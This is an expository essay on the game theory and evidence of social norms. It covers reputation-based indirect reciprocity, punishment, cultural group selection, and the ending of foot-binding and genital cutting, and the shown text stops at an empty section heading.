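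The standard model uses the donation game. Two members of a large group meet at random, one as the donor and the other as the recipient. The donor can give the recipient a benefit b at a smaller cost c, or can refuse. In a single encounter the donor does better by refusing, but each member also has a good or bad reputation that donors can take into account. A norm in this model consists of an action rule for whom to help and an assessment rule for whose reputation becomes good or bad after each observed act.

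### Four assessment rules and one lost parcel

*Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* lists the four most common assessment rules. Each cell below gives the donor's new reputation.

| Assessment rule | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
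| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Suppose everyone starts with a good reputation and the action rule is to help good people and refuse bad ones. Ann means to help Ben, but her parcel gets lost in the post. Onlookers see a refusal, so her reputation becomes bad under all four rules. She can repair it by helping someone good the next time she is a donor. But if she is a recipient first, the donor, Carl, will refuse her, as the action rule requires.

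Under simple standing and stern judging, Carl keeps his good reputation when he refuses Ann, so her accident damages only her own. Under image scoring and shunning, he gets a bad reputation for refusing her, and the next donor who meets him will refuse him. Each member is equally likely to be donor or recipient in their next encounter, so Ann will be refused once, on average, before her next turn as a donor. Each bad reputation therefore creates about one more before it is cleared, and new accidents add to the total. If 1% of attempts to help fail, half the group will have bad reputations by the time each member has been a donor about 70 times, and eventually almost everyone will. With the same accident rate under simple standing or stern judging, about 99% of the group has a good reputation at any time.

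Image scoring also rewards helping people who never help. Carl could have kept his good name by helping Ann, so anyone who cares about their reputation has a reason to help everyone. Once everyone does that, people who refuse to help lose nothing by it. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* recounts how later theorists showed that cooperation under image scoring is unstable once people sometimes fail to give help they intended to give. Under shunning, Carl loses his good name whatever he does, so he has no reason to help Ann. Shunning is therefore stable, but hardly anyone in the group helps.

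Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, calculate how much a good reputation is worth to find out when a rule does hold. Under simple standing and stern judging, it is worth exactly b, because a reputation lasts until its owner's next turn as a donor, and on average the owner will be a recipient once before then. A donor who helps a good person therefore gives up c to keep a reputation worth b.

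Mistakes reduce that return. Let μ be the chance that the group records the wrong verdict, e the chance that an attempt to help fails, and d the chance that a refusal passes for help. Cooperation is then stable only if

b/c > 1 / ((1 − 2μ)(1 − e)(1 − d)).

With all three at 10%, the benefit of help must be at least 1.54 times its cost. This condition is the same for both rules, but people who depart from stern judging lose more on average. That may help explain why stern judging does better in simulations of competing strategies.

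### How 4,096 candidates became eight

None of the four rules in the table uses the donor's earlier reputation. Image scoring is a first-order rule because it depends only on what the donor did. The other three are second-order rules because they also depend on the recipient's reputation. A third-order rule adds the donor's earlier reputation, so it must specify a verdict for each of eight cases (two donor reputations, two recipient reputations and two actions). The action rule specifies what the donor does in each of four cases (two donor reputations and two recipient reputations). With two options in each of the twelve cases, there are 2¹², or 4,096, possible norms.

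Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined all of them in two papers, *How should we define goodness?* (2004) and *The leading eight* (2006). According to *Local reputation, local selection, and the leading eight norms*, a norm had to keep cooperation high, with an average payoff close to the maximum of b − c, even when people made mistakes in acting or in reporting what they saw. It also had to resist people who never help and small numbers of people following any other action rule. Eight norms met these criteria, and they work even if the benefit of help is only slightly greater than its cost.

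The eight norms share four principles, as summarized by Glynatsi and colleagues. Good people help each other and stay good by doing so. Anyone who refuses to help a good person becomes bad. A good person may refuse to help a bad one without losing their good reputation. A bad person can become good again by helping a good one. The principles don't settle how to judge a good person who helps a bad one, a bad person who helps a bad one, or a bad person who refuses to help a bad one. Each of these three cases can be judged good or bad, which gives eight norms (2³). Simple standing and stern judging are among them. Image scoring and shunning are not, because they violate the third principle.

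Later work compared the successful norms to find the best one. In the simulation in *Stern-Judging*, where each of many tribes lives under a single norm and all reputations are public, stern judging won. Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2016), in *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies*, found that which norms promote cooperation depends on the size of the community. Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018), in *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation*, let norms use past reputations too, so a rule could be more complicated than any of the 4,096. They found that stern judging again had the best combination of high cooperation and low complexity, reaching more than 90% cooperation while ignoring past reputations. Its lead over the others was clearest when using complicated rules lowered people's payoffs.

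All the results so far assume that the whole group shares one opinion of each member. Under that assumption, stern judging looks like the best norm available because it is simple, stable and highly cooperative. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* compares the assumption to having a central authority that watches everyone and assigns reputations.

### When people disagree about who is good

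Without such an authority, a single misunderstanding can spread. Suppose Dan thinks Ann is good, but Eve thinks Ann is bad because she misread something Ann did. They both watch Carl help Ann. Under stern judging, Dan concludes that Carl is good and Eve concludes that he is bad, so they now disagree about two people. They would also have disagreed about Carl if he had refused to help Ann.

A short calculation shows where this leads. If each onlooker misreads 5% of acts, Dan and Eve see the same act the same way 90.5% of the time. Let a be the share of people they agree about. They agree about a donor if they agree about the recipient and read the act alike, or if they disagree about both. Their agreement therefore settles where

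a = 0.905a + 0.095(1 − a),

which gives a = 1/2. They end up agreeing no more often than two people tossing coins. The result is the same at any error rate above zero, since rarer errors only delay it. At 5%, they already agree about fewer than 60% of people once everyone has been a donor ten times.

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues tested all the leading eight under these conditions in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018). In their simulations, 50 players formed their own opinions, saw 90% of the interactions between others, and misread 5% of what they saw. Receiving help was worth five times what the helper gave up. Players could follow the norm being tested, always help, or never help, and over time they tended to copy whoever was doing well. The table shows how each norm answers the three open questions and how often players followed it.

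| Norm | Good person helps a bad one | Bad person helps a bad one | Bad person refuses a bad one | Share of time in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Good | Good | Bad | 30.0% |
| L2, consistent standing | Bad | Good | Bad | 89.1% |
| L3, simple standing | Good | Good | Good | 0.5% |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | 0.1% |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | 0.5% |
| L6, stern judging | Bad | Bad | Good | 0.0% |
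| L7, staying | Good | Bad | Bad | 24.4% |
| L8, judging | Bad | Bad | Bad | 50.0% |

The four norms that almost disappeared are the four under which a bad person becomes good by refusing to help another bad person. People who never help can therefore improve their reputations by refusing one another. In mixed groups, followers of these norms regarded between 31% and 50% of these non-helpers as good. The figure was highest for stern judging, whose followers ended up assigning reputations at random. L8 survived better, but only because its followers came to regard everyone as bad and stopped helping, which made them indistinguishable from people who never help.

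Consistent standing clearly performed best, but even with it, average cooperation rarely exceeded 65%. A group in which everyone follows it recovers from any single disagreement, but so slowly that new errors can occur first. The 89.1% figure came from a contest with only two rivals. Hilbe and colleagues also found that norms differing from it in a single entry could invade.

Making opinions private therefore moved the top-ranked norm to last place. Okada, Sasaki and Nakai (2017), in *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators*, had already found that cooperation becomes unstable when people judge privately, and that some norms which sustain it under public monitoring no longer can. The best norm for a group depends on what its members can observe and how well they can share it. Stern judging may work in a village where everyone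 gossips, but probably not in a city whose residents see different parts of one another's conduct.

Gossip can also help. Hilbe and colleagues point to experiments in which it changed people's beliefs and aligned their behaviour, even when everyone had seen the same events. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, cooperation can become stable again when people hold more nuanced opinions of each other than "good" or "bad".

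### Letting every norm compete

Testing a norm against only two extreme strategies can make it look better than it is, as consistent standing's trouble with similar norms suggests. In *Computational evolution of social norms in well-mixed and group-structured populations*, Murase and Hilbe (2024) used a supercomputer to let all third-order norms compete at once. There are 2,080 of these norms rather than 4,096, because most come in pairs that differ only in which label means "good". Murase and Hilbe ran about 550 million simulations of a million donation games each, with private opinions.

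When anyone could meet anyone, average cooperation stayed below 20%. People following norms such as L1, L2 and L7 could displace people who never help. But once nearly everyone cooperates, unconditional helpers do about as well as norm followers and are less affected by errors. Unconditional helpers can therefore become common by chance, directly or by way of other norms, and people who never help then take over.

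Cooperation was much higher when the population consisted of many groups of 50, whose members interacted only with one another and seldom copied outsiders. It became almost complete for a wide range of benefits and error rates. Groups that cooperated were more successful, so others copied them. A few groups whose members never helped also survived, which kept unconditional helpers from taking over everywhere. Cooperation reached this level only if there were enough groups and third-order norms were available. With second-order norms alone, it mostly stayed below 50%.

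The most successful norm was L1, which had previously received little attention. Under L1, helping is always good, and refusing is bad unless a good person refuses a bad one. L1 differs from simple standing mostly in how it judges a bad person who refuses another bad person. That difference determines whether the norm can get started among people who never help. Simple standing is evolutionarily stable, so it lasts once it is common, but it almost never spreads from a small beginning. As with the good equilibrium in the stag hunt, a group starting from defection would be very unlikely to reach it.

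A norm that helps a group reach cooperation may not be the one it ends up with. Yamamoto, Okada and colleagues (2017), in *A norm knockout method on indirect reciprocity to reveal indispensable norms*, borrowed a technique from genetics and removed norms from a simulated population one at a time. Strict norms eliminated the defectors, and most of the population then moved gradually to more tolerant ones. Cooperation never appeared without certain strict norms, though their importance would not be clear from the final population alone.

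Murase, Kim and Baek (2022), in *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations*, added a neutral reputation to the model, which raised the number of possibilities to more than thirty billion. They found that four rules describe all the successful norms, with the leading eight as a special case. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), agents learn from experience whether to help people with good reputations. Under image scoring, they learn to help if γq > c/b, where q is the chance of seeing a partner's reputation and γ is the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to the present one. If the helper gives up c = 2 and the recipient gains b = 5, agents with γ = 0.9 need to see reputations more than about 44% of the time. But these agents always refused to help people with bad reputations, so the result doesn't answer the objection that Carl would do better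 by helping Ann.

*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) finds 128 assessment rules that sustain high cooperation and resist free riders in games where several people contribute to a shared project. In their common pattern, a good person helps if all the others are good and withholds help if exactly one of them is bad. In a group of five, however, withholding help because of one bad member also hurts three good ones, which a sanction aimed only at the offender would avoid.

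### Punishment can stabilise anything

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson analysed such sanctions in *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups* (1992). They considered what they called moralistic strategies, whose followers obey the rule, punish anyone who doesn't, and also punish anyone who fails to punish. Their most important result is that punishment can allow any other behaviour to evolve, as well as cooperation.

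Suppose ten farmers follow a rule that each must burn part of the harvest. Each farmer loses 2 by doing so, and nobody benefits. If one of them breaks the rule, each of the other nine gives up 0.5 to make the offender lose 1. Breaking the rule saves 2 but leads to a loss of 9, so nobody wants to break it. A farmer who burns the grain but doesn't punish an offender saves 0.5, then loses at least 8 when the others punish that failure, so nobody wants to stop enforcing the rule. This reasoning doesn't depend on whether the rule is beneficial, so it applies equally to a rule to repair the dam and a rule to beat one's children, provided that the punishment is severe enough.

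While everyone complies, nobody has to punish anyone, so enforcement uses no resources. An outsider who saw ten farmers burning grain with no punishment in sight might conclude that they value the custom, even if they comply only because of the threat. The threat is harder to establish than to maintain. If only two of the ten were willing to punish, an offender would lose at most 2, which is too little to give anyone a reason to comply.

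The folk theorem had already shown that both good and bad patterns of behavior can last in repeated games. Boyd and Richerson's result explains how this can happen in large groups, where withdrawing cooperation is a poor response to defection because it also hurts those who cooperate.

Disapproval can enforce a norm, as punishment does. *Modelling social norms* (Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez, 2024) describes an early model by the economist George Akerlof in which a person who breaks a norm loses reputation in proportion to the share of people who believe in it. Suppose obeying the norm lowers a person's payoff by 2, and the loss of reputation from breaking it would lower the payoff by 3 if everyone believed in the norm. Someone who privately rejects the norm will still obey it as long as more than two-thirds of the others believe in it. If 70% believe in it, the other 30% obey too. The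 model therefore predicts that a norm can persist even though it makes people worse off and some of those who obey it think it is wrong.

### What punishment costs in experiments

Economists usually study punishment with public-goods games. Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton used one in *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008). In each round, the three members of a group received 20 tokens each and decided how many to put into a common project. Each token contributed paid 0.5 tokens to every member, so it cost the contributor 0.5 and gained the group 0.5 overall. If everyone contributed everything, each member earned 30 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. In some groups, members could then pay 1 token to take 3 away from another member.

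Each token spent on that kind of punishment reduces the group's total by 4 tokens. Suppose two members each spend 3 tokens to punish a free rider, who loses 18, so the group loses 24 in total. If the free rider then contributes all 20 tokens in every later round, the group gains 10 per round and recovers the loss in three rounds. Punishment near the end of a game leaves too few rounds to recover the loss this way.

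Earlier experiments had mostly lasted about ten rounds, and often found that punishment raised contributions but cost more than the extra contributions were worth. Gächter, Renner and Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds. The chance to punish did not leave groups better off in the short games, but it clearly did in the long ones. Groups paid for punishment early on, while members were learning that free riders would be punished. Later, the threat was mostly enough to sustain cooperation, so groups kept the gains at little cost. How good a norm looks can therefore depend on how long we observe it, and a ten-round experiment covers mainly the early period, when enforcement costs the most.

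The benefit also depends on whom people punish. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a similar game with 1,120 participants in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds with punishment, and each token put into the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member. People in every city punished free riders, but in some cities they also often punished members who had contributed at least as much as the punisher, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment. Contributions averaged 18 of a possible 20 tokens in Boston, where this was rare, and under 6 in Athens, where it was common.

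Punishing contributors can remove the incentive to contribute. A member who contributes all 20 tokens gets 8 back, so contributing costs 12. If free riders lose an average of 15 tokens to punishment and contributors lose none, contributing is the better choice. If contributors also lose an average of 4, the difference falls to 11 and free riding becomes the better choice, even though the group is spending more on punishment.

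Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter found that people punished contributors more in societies where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weaker. This correlation comes from 16 groups of participants, mostly students, and doesn't establish cause. But the results differed greatly even though all the participants had the same means of punishment. A sanction helps only when people broadly agree about who deserves it, and an assessment rule provides that agreement. Such agreement may be less common than the models assume. Glynatsi and colleagues describe people's behaviour as largely consistent with the principles behind the leading eight, but note mixed evidence on whether people think refusing to help a bad person is justified.

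### Comparing norms that produce the same behaviour

Two norms can lead people to do the same things and still differ in value, because one costs more to enforce. C(N) is this enforcement cost in the expression for a norm's value. Glynatsi and colleagues extend their model to punishment, which lets us calculate an example.

Suppose helping lowers the donor's payoff by 2 and raises the recipient's by 3, reputations are public, and the group uses stern judging. Under the first norm, donors refuse to help people with bad reputations. Under the second, they also give up 0.5 to make the bad person lose 1. Under the third, they give up 2 to make the bad person lose 3. Under the second and third norms, a donor who refuses to help a bad person but doesn't punish them also becomes bad, so everyone has a reason to punish. The table gives the combined payoff of donor and recipient per encounter when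 the group records the wrong verdict 5% or 20% of the time.

| Response to a bad reputation | 5% of verdicts wrong | 20% of verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to help | 0.95 | 0 |
| Spend 0.5 to take away 1 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Spend 2 to take away 3 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

With 5% of verdicts wrong, people help in 95% of encounters under all three norms. The norms prescribe the same behaviour towards good people and differ only in the other 5% of encounters. Refusing to help is best because it is enough to sustain cooperation. Punishment lowers payoffs without any further benefit, and since everyone here follows the norm, it falls only on people whom the record has wrongly marked as bad.

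When 20% of verdicts are wrong, refusal no longer sustains cooperation. Acting well improves the chance of a good reputation by only 60 percentage points, so the return on helping is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, which is less than the 2 that a helper gives up. People stop helping and the payoff is 0. Mild punishment makes a good reputation worth 4 instead of 3, which raises the return to 2.4 and restores cooperation. The group gains 1 in 80% of encounters and loses 1.5 in the rest, for an average of 0.5.

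Severe punishment raises the return on helping to 3.6, so cooperation is even more secure, and this norm would rank first if we judged norms by that security. But the group now loses 5 every time a donor meets someone with a bad reputation, and its average payoff is lower than if nobody ever helped anyone. Still, nobody can gain by abandoning the norm alone, because a donor who declined to punish would become a target.

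Some of that loss depends on what happens to the penalty. If the 3 taken from a bad person went into a common fund instead of being destroyed, the group would lose only the 2 spent on each punishment, and the average payoff would rise from −0.2 to 0.4. Giving the money to the person who imposes the penalty would be risky, because that person would then have a reason to find fault.

The group could also spend money on better records. Reducing wrong verdicts from 20% to 5% would let it stop using punishment and raise its payoff from 0.5 to 0.95, so more accurate records would be worth up to 0.45 per encounter.

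## Whether groups move from worse norms to better ones

A group might gain from keeping more accurate records without any one member having a reason to start keeping them. Many people still trust groups to find such improvements eventually, and conclude that a norm that has lasted for centuries is probably good.

### The argument from survival

The argument has three premises.

1. Groups differ in their norms.
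2. Groups with better norms prosper more than others.
3. Less prosperous groups copy the prosperous ones, or lose their land and members to them.

If all three are true, better norms spread and worse ones disappear, a process researchers call cultural group selection. This process gives us reason to think an existing norm is good only if it also works faster than changes in the circumstances that make norms good or bad.

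Biologists have long doubted that competition between groups explains much animal behaviour. An animal that sacrifices itself for its group leaves fewer offspring than its selfish neighbours, so selfishness spreads within the group before the group can benefit. A norm that is an equilibrium isn't undermined in this way, because nobody gains by abandoning it alone. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) write that nearly all evolutionary biologists would accept an important role for group selection where a social interaction has several stable equilibria.

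### How groups differ

Selection among groups can act only on differences that survive the movement of people between them. Bell, Richerson and McElreath, in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope*, compared neighbouring groups and concluded that selection among large groups is more plausible for cultural differences than for genetic ones. Migrants keep their genes but may adopt the customs of their new group. Richerson and colleagues attribute this to people's tendency to copy the majority and to punish those who break local rules.

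In *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, Smith (2020) finds that the evidence for copying the majority is rather weak. In cooperation experiments, people more often copy whoever earns the most, which can reduce cooperation because the top earners tend to be the most selfish. Groups may also behave differently from one another because their members respond sensibly to different conditions, without having learned different norms.

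Smith adds that stated norms can be a poor guide to behaviour. The Mukogodo of Kenya say they prefer sons, probably because their higher-status neighbours do, but they invest more in their daughters. Tibetan pastoralists show the same mismatch. Competition between groups can act only on what people do, so a researcher who records what they say may not be tracking the behaviour that competition affects.

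Punishment is the more convincing of the two mechanisms, since Boyd and Richerson showed in 1992 that it can stabilise almost any behaviour. But it makes bad norms as hard to change as good ones.

### What successful groups are good at

Richerson and colleagues describe the Nuer and the Dinka, two cattle-keeping peoples of what is now South Sudan. Nuer customs about bridewealth, the payment a groom's family makes to the bride's, led them to maintain larger tribes, so they could field larger forces. The Nuer expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and often absorbed the Dinka they defeated.

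This is good evidence that a norm can spread because it helps a group win. But people may not live better under that norm than under the other group's. Suppose one custom gives each member a payoff of 5, and another gives each member 4 but lets the group field twice as many fighters. The second may spread by conquest, and the result looks even worse if we count the losers' payoffs. Smith calls the evidence for some forms of cultural group selection irrefutable, and cites farmers replacing hunter-gatherers and the colonisation of the Americas. Few people would take the colonisation of the Americas as proof that the winners' norms were better for everyone affected.

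Success in war or trade is therefore a different standard from any of the welfare functions. A norm that makes a group successful by making its members healthier, richer or more willing to help one another does well by both standards, but a norm that makes them fiercer may bring success without improving their welfare.

### Copying a more successful neighbour

In *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (2002), Boyd and Richerson argue that better norms can spread without groups destroying each other, because people can imitate successful outsiders. The Cultural Evolution Society's *Unit 5*, a teaching text based on their work, uses a simplified model. The table gives one person's payoff for each combination of norms.

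| | Partner follows the new norm | Partner follows the old norm |
|---|---|---|
| You follow the new norm | 3 | 0.5 |
| You follow the old norm | 2 | 1 |

If everyone follows the new norm, each person gets 3 instead of 1. But if a share p of the group follows it, a follower averages 0.5 + 2.5p and everyone else averages 1 + p. Followers do better only when p is above one third. In simulations where people tended to copy those who did better, the new norm almost never spread from a starting share of 30% or less.

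A partner who follows the new norm gives you a benefit of 1 whichever norm you follow. This benefit raises both averages by the same amount, so it doesn't change the threshold. A group will drop the new norm if fewer than a third of its members follow it at the start, however much good it does for everyone.

The result changes when people can observe another group. In one simulation, the new norm started with 60% of the first group and 10% of the second. People interacted only within their own group but occasionally compared themselves with an outsider. When 1% of comparisons were with outsiders, the new norm took over the first group but failed to spread in the second. At 2%, it took over both. People who copied an outsider did badly in their own group at first, and many went back to the old norm, but others adopted the new one quickly enough for the group to reach the threshold. The benefit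 that had no effect within a group now helps the norm spread, because it is part of the difference between the outsider's payoff of 3 and the observer's payoff of 1.

Boyd and Richerson add that imitation lets a group combine useful norms from different groups. A group could take its rules for settling debts from one neighbour and its rules for sharing water from another, which would be impossible if norms spread only when one group replaced another.

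Imitation requires people to see both the norm and its results. The Cultural Evolution Society text describes Pacific islanders who built wooden control towers after the Second World War and copied American soldiers' drills, hoping to become as rich as the Americans. They could see what the soldiers did but not which parts produced the wealth. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* contrasts a radio antenna, which neighbouring crews can see and copy, with a good bookkeeping system, which they may never notice. *Interethnic Interaction, Strategic Bargaining Power, and the Dynamics of Cultural Norms* points out that people may copy any of a successful group's norms, including those that don't benefit the group. Imitation therefore works best for norms with quick, visible effects, such as a better way to share a fishing ground. It is less reliable for norms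 about punishment or child-rearing, whose effects take years to appear and have many other possible causes.

### Outlasting a neighbour

Even if people can't tell which norms work, groups with worse ones may die out. In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate how fast this happens. Turchin reports their figures in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. The share of clans that disappeared per 25-year generation ranged from 1.6% to 31.3% among different peoples, with a median of 16.7%. Most members of a defeated clan survived and joined relatives elsewhere.

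Suppose that only clans with the worse norm disappear, and that surviving clans fill the gaps in proportion to their numbers. At the median extinction rate, the ratio of clans with the better norm to those with the worse one would grow by 20% per generation. The table shows how long the better norm would take to rise from 10% of clans to 90%.

| Clans with the worse norm lost per generation | Generations | Years |
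|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 272 | about 6,800 |
| 16.7% | 24 | about 600 |
| 31.3% | 12 | about 300 |

Real selection would be slower, since clans also lose wars through bad luck or bad terrain. If 20% of clans with the worse norm and 10% of those with the better one disappeared each generation, the same change would take more than 900 years. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated that a single beneficial trait would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way.

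Even those figures apply only to norms that differ from clan to clan. Turchin argues that whole language groups in New Guinea disappear far more slowly, so selection among norms shared by a whole language group is very weak. The survival of more than a thousand languages there suggests the same. Richerson and colleagues acknowledge that the New Guinea cases contain little information about which cultural differences selection might have favoured. Extinction could explain the slow growth of large societies, but it can't show that a norm from 1800 suits people living in 2026.

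### Close-knit groups

Some scholars have defended the argument from survival for a narrower range of norms. In *Order without Law* (1991), the legal scholar Robert Ellickson described how ranchers in Shasta County, California, dealt with straying cattle. The law made an owner's liability depend on whether the land was "open" or "closed" range, but neighbours mostly ignored the difference. They followed a norm that owners answer for what their animals do, kept rough accounts of favours and damage, and gossiped about anyone who didn't do their share.

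Ellickson proposed that members of close-knit groups develop norms that maximise their total welfare in everyday dealings with one another. A group is close-knit in his sense if information circulates easily and power is spread widely enough for members to sanction each other. These conditions remove several of the obstacles above. Neighbours who meet every week can see what a rule does and try a different one, so change doesn't depend on another group conquering them.

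Ellickson made no such claim about outsiders. He also studied the customs of nineteenth-century whalers, which settled who owned a harpooned whale but did nothing to stop the fleets from killing too many. Even members of a close-knit group who know everything about each other may be stuck with a worse norm. Hunters who all hunt hare, for example, may keep doing so even though they can see that hunting stag together would be better.

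In *Social Norms and Economic Theory* (1989), the political theorist Jon Elster rejected the broader idea that norms exist because they are useful. His example was the norm against offering to buy someone's place in a queue. The sale would leave nobody else worse off, so the norm prevents a Pareto improvement. Elster also argued that a norm's benefits don't explain its existence unless we can identify how they help keep it going. The ban on selling places might protect people from pressure or keep professional queuers out. But if we can invent a benefit for any norm after the fact, finding one is weak evidence that the norm survived because of it.

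The legal scholar Eric Posner argued in *Law, Economics, and Inefficient Norms* (1996) that even close-knit groups may have norms that serve them badly. Nobody is in charge of updating a norm when conditions change, so norms fall behind. Members can also have strategic reasons to block a change that would benefit the group. Smith's review supports part of this objection, since it finds that people try to shape norms in their own interest where they can. This produces norms that benefit the group when everyone's fortunes depend on the group's, as in a war, but otherwise the norm may suit whoever had most influence over it.

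Ellickson's claim is the most plausible version of the argument from survival. It gives some reason to trust long-standing customs among neighbours with roughly equal power, if conditions have stayed much the same. Few of the norms that people defend as ancient meet these conditions.

### What holds a bad norm in place

People can be stuck with a norm for at least three reasons, which call for different remedies. The simplest is that anyone who changes alone loses by it. Suppose that when two people meet, each gets 4 if both follow the old norm, 6 if both follow the new one, and 0 if they follow different norms. A person then does better by following the new norm only if more than 40% of the others do. If followers of the old norm also impose a penalty of 5 on anyone they meet who follows the new one, this share rises to 60%. The share that must change before the rest have reason to follow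 is the group's tipping point. Until it is reached, people may keep to the old norm even if they all know that everyone would prefer the new one.

A group may also fail to change because its members are wrong about what the others think. In pluralistic ignorance, most people privately reject a norm but believe that most others accept it. Bicchieri's example of the veil is one case, and Muldoon (2018), in *Understanding Norms and Changing Them*, calls Hans Christian Andersen's story of the emperor's new clothes an exemplary account of it. In the game above, the whole group could be ready to switch, but if each member thinks that only a fifth of the others are, nobody will switch, and each will take the others' silence as confirmation that few are ready.

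A 2020 study by Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott found that most young married men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home, but underestimated how many other men did. Telling them the true level of support made them more willing to help their wives look for work, and some months later the wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for jobs outside the home. Correcting such a misperception is inexpensive, but it works only when the truth is encouraging. If most men had opposed women working, publishing the figure might have discouraged the minority who supported it.

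Some people follow a norm because they think it is right. Kelly and Davis, in *Social Norms and Human Normative Psychology*, argue that when people fully acquire a norm, they want to follow it and enforce it on others for its own sake. They contrast this with Bicchieri's account, which implies that reformers should focus on what people believe about one another's beliefs. Correcting those beliefs would free someone who conforms reluctantly but would do little to change a grandmother who thinks the custom is a duty. She may still act against it, since Kelly and Davis allow that stronger motives can override a norm.

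Most real norms probably have some followers who are waiting for others to change, some who are mistaken about what others think, and some who are convinced the norm is right. A reformer needs to know how many there are of each, but can't tell from public behaviour alone, because any mixture can produce the same behaviour.

### How foot-binding ended

For about a thousand years, many Chinese families bound their daughters' feet in childhood, which broke the bones and left the girls partly disabled for life. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie explained why the custom lasted so long and ended so quickly. On his account, binding began in a very unequal society as a sign of a woman's fidelity, and spread as families competed for good marriages. Once men's families expected it, no family could stop without spoiling its daughters' marriage prospects.

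Suppose a marriage is worth 10 to a daughter's family and footbinding lowers that by 4. A family that binds gets 6. A family that doesn't gets 10 times the chance of finding a husband whose family will accept natural feet, so it does better only if that chance is above 60%. If husbands' families accept natural feet only when they have given up binding themselves, and matches are random, a family does better by giving up binding only once more than 60% of families have done so.

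From the 1870s, reformers got round this by setting up societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise meant that members' daughters could find husbands among members' sons. If members arrange half of their children's marriages inside the society and the rest at random, and the society includes a share s of all families, a member's daughter has a 0.5 + 0.5s chance of marrying a member's son. This is above 60% once s exceeds 20%, and a society whose members marry only each other could be even smaller.

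Mackie cites figures for Dingxian, a conservative rural area south of Beijing. Among women there, 99% of those born before 1890 had bound feet, but the practice had vanished among girls born after about 1919. Footbinding had lasted a thousand years and ended within one generation, as we would expect if families had been waiting for one another to stop.

Another explanation also fits the timing. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates argue that binding kept young girls sitting at spinning and other handwork that their families depended on, and that factory-made thread and cloth then destroyed the value of that work. If they are right, the norm ended because binding no longer benefited families economically, and the pledge societies may have had less to do with the change in the countryside. The two accounts are compatible, since families could have become willing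 to stop as the work lost its value but held off because of their daughters' marriage prospects.

### Genital cutting and the evidence from Sudan

Mackie applied the same account to female genital cutting, the removal or injury of part of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. He predicted that it could end as suddenly as foot-binding did if intermarrying families gave it up together. The year after his article appeared, the Senegalese village of Malicounda Bambara publicly declared that it would stop, following an education programme run by the organisation Tostan. Thousands of other communities later made similar declarations, and international agencies adopted much of Mackie's approach.

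In *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm* (2015), Charles Efferson, Sonja Vogt and colleagues tested the account in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. They reasoned that if families cut their daughters because others do, each community should be close to one of two equilibria, with nearly every girl cut or nearly none. Families there decorate a girl's feet with henna when she is cut, usually before she starts school. Because parents might not answer honestly if asked, the researchers instead looked for henna on the feet of girls who had just enrolled.

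Cutting rates varied continuously across the communities, with many in the middle, rather than dividing them into two kinds. Families who cut lived alongside families who didn't. Efferson and colleagues concluded that cutting in this region was not a matter of coordination, and that there might be no tipping point for a programme to push communities past.

The main reply is that families differ. Suppose that out of 100 families, 30 will cut their daughters whatever others do, 30 never will, and 40 do what the majority does. This community has one equilibrium with 70 families cutting and another with 30, neither close to all or none. If the proportions vary from one village to the next, a survey of many villages could find almost any rate, even though many families in each are following the majority. The village may also be the wrong unit to study, because if families look for spouses among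 their kin or in other villages, neighbours may belong to different marriage markets and have no reason to do the same thing.

Mackie had also moved beyond explaining cutting purely as a marriage convention. His later work with John LeJeune and his 2018 paper *Social Norms Change* emphasise people's beliefs about what others do and approve of. Fieldwork in Senegal and The Gambia, published by Bettina Shell-Duncan and colleagues in 2011, supports such a change. They found that marriage mattered less than relations among women, since being cut helped a young wife gain the acceptance and support of the older women in her husband's household.

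These replies keep the idea that families influence one another, but they drop the prediction that made it easy to test. A theory that allows any cutting rate has to be tested with other evidence, such as what families do when their neighbours change. The Sudanese result is still strong evidence against the simplest version, in which everyone is waiting for everyone else and one public promise will let them all stop.

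The difference affects whom reformers should try to persuade. Suppose 70 of the community's 100 families are cutting. If a campaign permanently persuades 21 of the 40 followers to stop, 49 families are left cutting, so the other 19 followers stop too and the community settles at 30. If it instead persuades 21 of the 30 most committed families, all 40 followers stop and only 9 families are left. Efferson, Vogt and Ernst Fehr similarly warned in 2020 that programmes that reach the most easily persuaded people may have little effect on anyone else. Disagreement can also be useful. In a 2016 study, Vogt and colleagues showed Sudanese audiences films in which members of an extended family argued about cutting, and this improved attitudes towards uncut girls.

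### Tipping points in the laboratory

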